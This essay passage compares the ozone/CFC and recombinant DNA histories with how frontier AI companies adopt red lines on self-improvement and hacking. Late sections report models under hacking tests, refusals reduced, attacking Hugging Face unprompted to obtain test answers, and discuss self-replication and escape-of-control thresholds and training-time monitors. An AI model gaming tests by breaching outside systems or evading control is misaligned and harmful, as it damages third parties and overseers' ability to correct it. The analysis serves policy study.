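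Commercial interest in gene cloning began early. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium. In 1976, Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use the method. By 1995, Berg and Singer were warning that close ties between universities and industry could strain the openness and trust that basic research depends on.

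In a 2008 essay in Nature, Berg wrote that most scientists in the field in the 1970s worked at public institutions and could meet and speak freely. By 2008, many worked for companies, where commercial considerations came first. He advised publicly funded scientists to agree with the public as early as possible on how to regulate a new technology, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research.

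Berg was generalising mainly from a case in which scientists had acted early. By his standard it is already too late for AI, since companies trained almost all of the notable models of 2025. The history of the ozone layer is better evidence about what happens when scientists have to start late.

### Fourteen years from warning to phase-out

General Motors' laboratories developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s. They were cheap, non-toxic and very stable, which made them useful in refrigerators and later in aerosol sprays, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. Their stability also makes them harmful. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light.

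In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a theory of what happens next. Ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom (Cl) off the CFC molecule, and the chlorine attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine turns ozone and single oxygen atoms into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

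DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes its response to the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. DuPont and other producers put $3–5 million into academic research on the theory, and DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans. It also promised in 1975 to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

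Consumers moved faster than either DuPont or the government. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In October 1976, when demand was already falling, federal agencies proposed phasing out most aerosol uses. European governments rejected the American approach, and producers there kept selling CFCs for sprays.

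The pressure then eased. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would destroy about 16 percent of the ozone, but its 1982 and 1983 reports lowered the estimate to 2 to 4 percent. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and the public thought that getting rid of the aerosols had solved the problem. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. It had already identified one of the most important, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth.

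In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted it, and nobody yet knew whether CFCs were the cause. In the summer of 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran the available models with realistic growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every case. Senior managers accepted their advice, and that September DuPont publicly supported international limits. A year later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by about the end of the century.

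DuPont supported the treaty but did not want to go beyond it. According to a chronology, *Additional Dates of Interest*, three US senators asked the company in February 1988 to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, writing that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Greenpeace quotes his letter in its hostile study *Du Pont*. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

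### Which pressure moved DuPont?

The best clue is the main new development of those twenty days, the report of the Ozone Trends Panel. The panel, a large group of scientists, had re-examined the measurements and found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, and he and Steed recommended a phase-out as soon as the report was public. The treaty, by contrast, was already six months old, consumers had not organised a new boycott, and substitutes were not ready. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that month that, according to company officials, alternatives for refrigeration were still at least five years away.

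That makes new evidence the most likely reason for the timing. But DuPont's managers also expected the report to bring stricter regulation sooner, so the evidence may have influenced them partly by changing what they thought governments would do. Maxwell and Briscoe think the outcome was essentially settled by 1986, when DuPont turned towards substitutes, and that the 1988 announcement sped up that shift.

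European companies read the same papers as American ones in the 1970s but kept selling CFCs for aerosols, so evidence was not enough without pressure from consumers or regulators. Substitutes were not enough either. DuPont knew of several by 1980 but shelved them because customers would not pay more while CFCs were on sale. Consumer pressure transformed the aerosol market, where alternatives were cheap, but had much less effect on refrigerators and air conditioners, whose buyers could not switch as easily.

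Regulation solved the problem of the substitutes' higher price. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFCs and that the substitute costs ten times as much. Switching adds $9, or less than 2 percent, to the price. A manufacturer has no reason to pay that while its rivals can still buy CFCs, but if everyone has to switch, customers will hardly notice. DuPont expected to charge 5 to 10 times as much for the substitutes, with fewer competitors able to make them. CFCs had been barely profitable since the aerosol market collapsed, so a worldwide ban could leave the company better off.

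Scholars weigh these causes differently. Peter Haas argues in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials had their greatest effect by influencing the United States and DuPont, whose decisions then changed everyone else's options. (Political scientists often apply his account of epistemic communities to Pugwash.) Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. Falkner argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) that companies did more than adapt to government standards, because they controlled the technology that made a ban possible.

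Parson (2003), in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, emphasises how experts organised what they knew. Official assessments gave negotiators a common account of the science, which individual papers had not done. After 1987, panels that included industry's own engineers reported which uses could do without CFCs and how soon, and governments tightened the treaty in response. On this account, outside scientists needed a process that got the people who knew how to build a refrigerator to say what was possible, but did not need that knowledge themselves.

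These explanations are compatible. Scientists established the danger, and DuPont's own staff carried the findings to its managers. The managers could accept the findings at a tolerable cost because a treaty was coming and they had something else to sell. McFarland, whose part is easy to overlook, had taken part in the scientific work, and the people in charge listened to him. Pugwash needed many members to achieve roughly the same combination.

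### How frontier AI compares

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–82 | CFCs, 1974–88 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who did the work?** | Mostly publicly funded researchers | Companies made CFCs; mostly outside scientists studied the harm | Companies build the models and hold much of the evidence |
| **Could anyone measure the harm?** | No, and none appeared | Yes, by 1988 | Yes for hacking; no for systems that do not exist yet |
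| **Was there a substitute?** | Weakened bacteria and secure laboratories | Costlier chemicals from the same companies | Safeguards for some dangers; nothing equally capable and known to be safe |
| **How many firms mattered?** | Very few at first | Fewer than six major producers | About five to ten |
| **Was regulation in prospect?** | Bills in Congress, which failed | Yes, national and then international | In force in the EU; uncertain in the United States |

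AI looks most like the CFC case in its small number of firms, which should make them easier to regulate or persuade one by one. It differs most in the availability of substitutes. DuPont could give up CFCs and still sell its customers other refrigerants. An AI company that stopped training more capable models could offer safer versions of its existing ones, but if its rivals carried on, its customers could leave for better models. The company would also be risking far more of its business. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, whereas AI models are almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

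Companies can meet some red lines and still sell their models. For example, they can filter out requests for help with biological weapons, or test a hacking model on a sealed network. These measures resemble the safeguards agreed at Asilomar, because they allow most of the work to continue. Scientists will probably have more success with such requests than with a demand to stop AI self-improvement, which the companies see as the way to win the race. A good substitute for self-improvement would be a method of building equally useful systems that people could show to be safe. Research on such methods may therefore do as much as another statement to make a red line acceptable.

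Who can measure the harm matters nearly as much. Scientists could sample the stratosphere from aircraft and measure ozone from the ground without DuPont's permission, but AI companies hold most of the comparable evidence. The attack on Hugging Face did real damage, but it was a single event with several possible explanations, not a worldwide trend that anyone could check. CFC producers had time to respond after the damage had begun because the ozone layer could recover. If an AI system might escape control for good, waiting for an equivalent of the Ozone Trends Panel would mean acting too late.

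Karpf complains that Anthropic favours rules that suit it better than its rivals. DuPont did much the same, and Maxwell and Briscoe regard such self-interest as useful. They recommend finding companies that would gain from regulation and forming coalitions of "the green and the greedy". But DuPont later fought limits on some of its own substitutes, which also damaged ozone, though less. Scientists could reasonably support a rule that a leading AI company wants, provided that the company does not write it alone.

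Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol are too few cases to show how often scientists succeed with companies, and people remember them largely because they turned out well. A fair count would include the makers of cigarettes and leaded petrol, who resisted the evidence against their products for decades. The two cases also can't show how much each cause contributed, since several were changing together in 1986 and 1987. Because the feared hazards of recombinant DNA never appeared, nobody knows whether the guidelines prevented a disaster or only delayed some harmless experiments. Governments also did not believe in either case that whoever moved first might gain a lasting military lead.

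The CFC case offers a warning about conditional promises. In 1975 DuPont said it would stop making CFCs if the evidence against them became strong enough, but it kept the right to decide when that had happened. For most of the next thirteen years it opposed further limits while standing by its promise, which Heckert repeated in his letter turning the senators down. The Ozone Trends Panel made that position much harder to hold because its scientists had measured the atmosphere themselves. Frontier AI companies make similar promises in their safety frameworks, and they usually also take the measurements used to judge whether the conditions have been met.

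## How far red lines have moved from statements into company practice

A company can put a red line into its own policy and still decide alone what the words mean, whether a model has reached the line and what happens then. Five degrees of uptake are worth telling apart:

1. **Mentioned.** The company, or a body that it listens to, refers to the red line in public.
2. **Adopted as a threshold.** The company names a capability or behaviour that corresponds to the line and tests its models for it.
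3. **Backed by a promised action.** The company says what it will do when a model reaches the threshold, such as stopping training.
4. **Checked by outsiders.** People whom the company doesn't control examine the model and the company's conduct.
5. **Enforced.** Somebody can stop or punish a company that breaks its promise.

A red line doesn't have to pass through these in order. California, for example, can fine a large developer for ignoring its own published safety framework, even if no outsider has tested the model.

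Even if companies adopted every red line, that wouldn't prove that scientists had caused it. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI (2023) followed in December, before the IDAIS scientists drew up their red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Anthropic's first policy already treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as a reason for stricter safeguards, so the company can't have got that idea from the Beijing statement. The scientists may have taken it from the companies, or both may have taken it from the researchers who tested GPT-4 for this ability in early 2023.

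Better evidence of influence would be a policy that cites the statement, or a company that soon afterwards accepts something it had resisted. The World Economic Forum (2025) mentioned the Beijing statement when it proposed a red line against unauthorised self-replication, but this is only a mention, and the Forum doesn't train models.

### From Beijing to Seoul

The Beijing red line on self-improvement is the best one to trace through the scale, because it forbids something the companies now openly want. Under the IDAIS statement, no system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and this includes building a successor.

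The signatories didn't say how much people would have to contribute for it to count as "assistance". A manager who tells an AI system to design and train its successor, and does nothing more, has given approval but no assistance. On a strict reading, fully automated AI research would therefore cross the line even if the chief executive had ordered it, though on a looser reading, signing off on the work might be enough.

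Two months later, governments and companies met at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Their ministers listed AI that replicates and adapts "without explicit human approval or permission" among the warning signs. The timing and the close similarity to the Beijing wording are probably the best sign that the statement reached governments, though "autonomous replication and adaptation" was already a standard term at the companies. The ministers wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit ended without any shared thresholds.

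The companies' promises in Seoul went further. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the AI Seoul Summit (2024). Each promised to publish thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and to explain how it had chosen them. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government said the companies would take advice on the thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate".

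The signatories had thus accepted the third degree of uptake in principle, and each could set its own red lines. By the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

### What three companies made of the line

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that does AI research. The table shows the versions in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

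| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | An AI agent better than human research scientists, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | AI that could replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the rate of progress that AI plausibly caused | AI that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost; a lower level covers substantial acceleration |
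| **Promised response** | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, logs of all important AI development, alignment tests, and a risk report that outsiders review | A case that the model is safe before release or large-scale internal use, and tighter security |
| **Who decides** | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | The chief executive and an internal safety officer | Internal councils |

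The three thresholds depend on how good the system is at research, or how much faster research has become, not on whether a human approved or assisted. A model that secretly made small improvements to itself would cross the Beijing line without reaching any of them, though other parts of the companies' policies deal with deceptive models. Conversely, a research programme in which people approved every step could reach Anthropic's threshold without crossing the Beijing line.

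Two companies have loosened their policies on copying, which is half of the red line. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for self-replication into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but no longer automatically triggers stricter safeguards. It said the abilities it first had in mind did not justify those safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI moved self-replication from the risks it tracks to a list of research subjects, because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Both changes came after the Beijing statement and went against it, which is evidence against the idea that the statement shaped these policies.

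The other half of the threshold is hard to measure. OpenAI gives the example of making a leap as large as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model in only four weeks. The company would have to sustain that speed for "several months" before this half applied. If "several" means six, the models would have made two and a half years' worth of progress, at the 2024 rate, before OpenAI had to stop.

*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint and adds that OpenAI never defined a generation of improvement or a superhuman research scientist. It also points out that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks but not for self-improvement. It proposes stopping when an independent body finds that a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. The two-month figure is arbitrary,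 as the post concedes, but people outside the company could at least tell when a model had reached it.

Anthropic's threshold is lower but has moved several times. Until February 2026, one trigger was a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level trigger. It is uncomfortable that the company dropped the test just as its models were getting close to meeting it, though the test may have been a bad one.

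In July Anthropic also clarified what counts as a doubling. Suppose AI used to advance by 10 units a year, but without help from AI it would now advance by only 4, because the easy ideas have run out. If AI tools bring the rate back up to 10, progress is two and a half times as fast as it would be without them. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the overall rate hasn't doubled. It reasons that such a trend might continue steadily rather than keep accelerating. This test is a sensible way to detect an explosion in capabilities, but it could easily miss AI taking over much of the research, which is closer to what worried the scientists in Beijing.

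### Has anyone crossed it?

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and had not dramatically accelerated progress. By September, Amodei was citing much faster progress as a reason for pacing. Anthropic decides whether "much faster" amounts to twice as fast.

Early in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in the same few days the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed the automated researcher among the company's main goals, together with "finding ways for people to remain part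 of the self-improvement loop".

Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The next month its technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and whether Google DeepMind has reached the lower of its two thresholds depends on which is right.

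No company has disclosed a system that built its successor without human help, so on public evidence nobody has crossed the Beijing line. But the companies have reworded it, and its key word, "assistance", remains undefined. OpenAI could say in 2028 that its automated researcher respects the line because people set the goals and approve the training runs. A Beijing signatory could reply that those people are only approving the work, which doesn't count as assistance. Nobody has turned the wording into a test, although the signatories asked for such tests to be ready before models came close to crossing the line.

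### How the promises to pause changed

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe, which is again a prisoner's dilemma.

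Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations that involve models at its AI research threshold:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close. It will then delay as needed to contain the risk, until it believes it has lost its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

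In the two-company example, A promises to slow down if B has slowed down or is too far behind to matter. That is a reasonable strategy for a company that fears exploitation. But the promise doesn't cover a close race against rivals whose safety measures are poor or unknown, which is roughly the race the companies are in. In such a race, Anthropic promises to explain itself, and its board and an independent trust must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that other companies create the risks anyway. Anthropic may still choose to pause.

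The change angered some people who had taken the old promise literally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy did tie the company to the mast. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe the company broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund also worry in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies will weaken their own policies.

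Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would have to announce the change, show that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more careful than the rival. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its use of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. By early 2026, all three companies had made their strictest promises depend partly on what competitors did.

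The companies have since done more than they promised. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model, although its policy didn't require it to. OpenAI paused some training in August. But when a company can start and end a pause as it likes, rivals have little reason to join in, and scientists can't hold the company to it.

### Who checks?

METR has done some of the most detailed outside work on the self-improvement threshold. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claims in a February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement, including an internal review of the report and some results of monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. In June, Anthropic reported that METR's testing of Mythos 5 was consistent with Anthropic's own judgement of the model. This was a more substantial check than a university department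 could have done alone, but METR worked with the evidence that Anthropic chose to share.

Anthropic has committed to a full external review only when a model crosses the AI research threshold and the published report leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. Its independent trust can also demand a review and must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company. This is a useful safeguard, but the trust is part of Anthropic's own structure, and outsiders have no right to start a review.

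The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more companies. A panel of independent experts grades them on public information and their answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which includes plans for controlling systems more capable than people. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so the companies may object to it as a grader. The panel also sees mostly public documents, so it can judge a company's policies better than whether the company follows them.

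### OpenAI's "critical" threshold and the Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a company's framework with events. The Beijing statement has a separate red line for hacking. OpenAI's framework classes a model as Critical, the highest level, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards to match.

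OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that it had been testing how well several models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. The models attacked Hugging Face, unprompted, to find the answers to the test.

Several outside experts thought this looked very much like the second ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, and Tyler Johnson of the watchdog the Midas Project both told Fortune that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level (Nolan, 2026, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnson could also see how OpenAI might disagree, since the flaws the models used may not have covered every level of severity and the threshold might require a deeper kind of attack. OpenAI could also dispute whether the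 target was well defended or the strategy new.

When Fortune asked whether the models were Critical, OpenAI did not answer directly and promised a technical report. On 7 August it said that a different model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra had played no part in the breach, and that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part, as High, one level below Critical. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical. This implies that the models that broke into Hugging Face were not designated Critical. OpenAI's posts of 7 and 18 August did not explain why the unreleased research model, the stronger of the attackers, fell short of that level.

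OpenAI did act, shutting down and encrypting the research model and asking METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to assess how its models had behaved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. New systems monitor its most capable models during training and testing, and staff should stop an activity if they can't dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

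This was less than a halt, because work on Astra continued wherever it met the new security rules. OpenAI has since released models under that name. It may still have kept its promise, since the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" the necessary safeguards, and the company wrote those itself in August. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 analysis, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to a Critical model. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August, two weeks before it labelled Astra Critical, it was still promising the update.

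OpenAI's use of a loophole had been disputed before. In February, safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without protections against the model misbehaving in large-scale internal use. OpenAI's framework seemed to require those protections for a model rated High for hacking. OpenAI replied that they were needed only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability. The models in July reportedly worked alone for days, and Johnson asked where the protections were.

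It is also unclear who inside OpenAI applies the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

The breach suggests that a threshold can influence a company even when the company itself decides whether the threshold has been met. OpenAI already had a category for a model like Astra and applied it publicly, although the label was embarrassing so soon after the breach. But OpenAI said it slowed down because of the incident, its own tests and rapid progress in its research, and did not list any scientists' statement among its reasons.

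Legal enforcement is beginning. In May OpenAI (2026) published a document linking its safety practices to California's frontier AI act and the European Union's code of practice. Under the California act, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. That puts a company's own promises at the fifth degree of the scale, though the penalty is trivial for OpenAI. The act also gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because it is hard to prove that a company broke one. The European Commission's larger fines and its power to order changes would deter companies more once it uses them.

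The companies themselves say that voluntary frameworks aren't enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, Lehane (2026) committed OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory rules based on what models can do. Anthropic writes in its current policy that outside bodies governing all the relevant developers should decide whether a safety argument is good enough. The IDAIS participants asked for much the same in Venice in 2024.

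### The deadline of December 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month to go, governments have not done so.

The Call left open which red lines to draw, and its own supporters have still not fully agreed on them. The Future Society, one of the three organisations behind the Call, held discussions on the question in Athens. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas, from loss of control and hacking to the manipulation of children, but the specific red lines in it "do not represent full consensus" among the participants. A diplomat drafting a treaty from the Call this year would therefore have had no agreed text to start from.

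The United Nations has discussed AI more than it has made decisions about it. Its General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, a month before the Call, so neither can be a response to it. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for agreed international red lines and complained that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). This is a clear case of mention, because Türk can't bind a state or a company.

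On 24 November the Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI, common ways of verifying risks, and independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted AI makers held to account, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted safeguards within a year, which is almost a year later than the Call's deadline. Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office, so his successor will have to pursue this. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the choice of the next Secretary-General critical.

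Individual governments have made more progress than the UN, but mostly on other questions. The EU's AI Act is binding, but legislators passed it before the Call. It bans uses of AI such as social scoring but doesn't prohibit a system from improving itself. The White House accord is newer and has no penalties. Nobody has turned the Beijing red line on self-improvement into a rule with an agreed test, an inspector and a sanction.

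The Call's supporters also suggested a possible ban on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons for longer, with UN talks dating back to 2014, but in November Guterres was still asking states to start negotiating a treaty.
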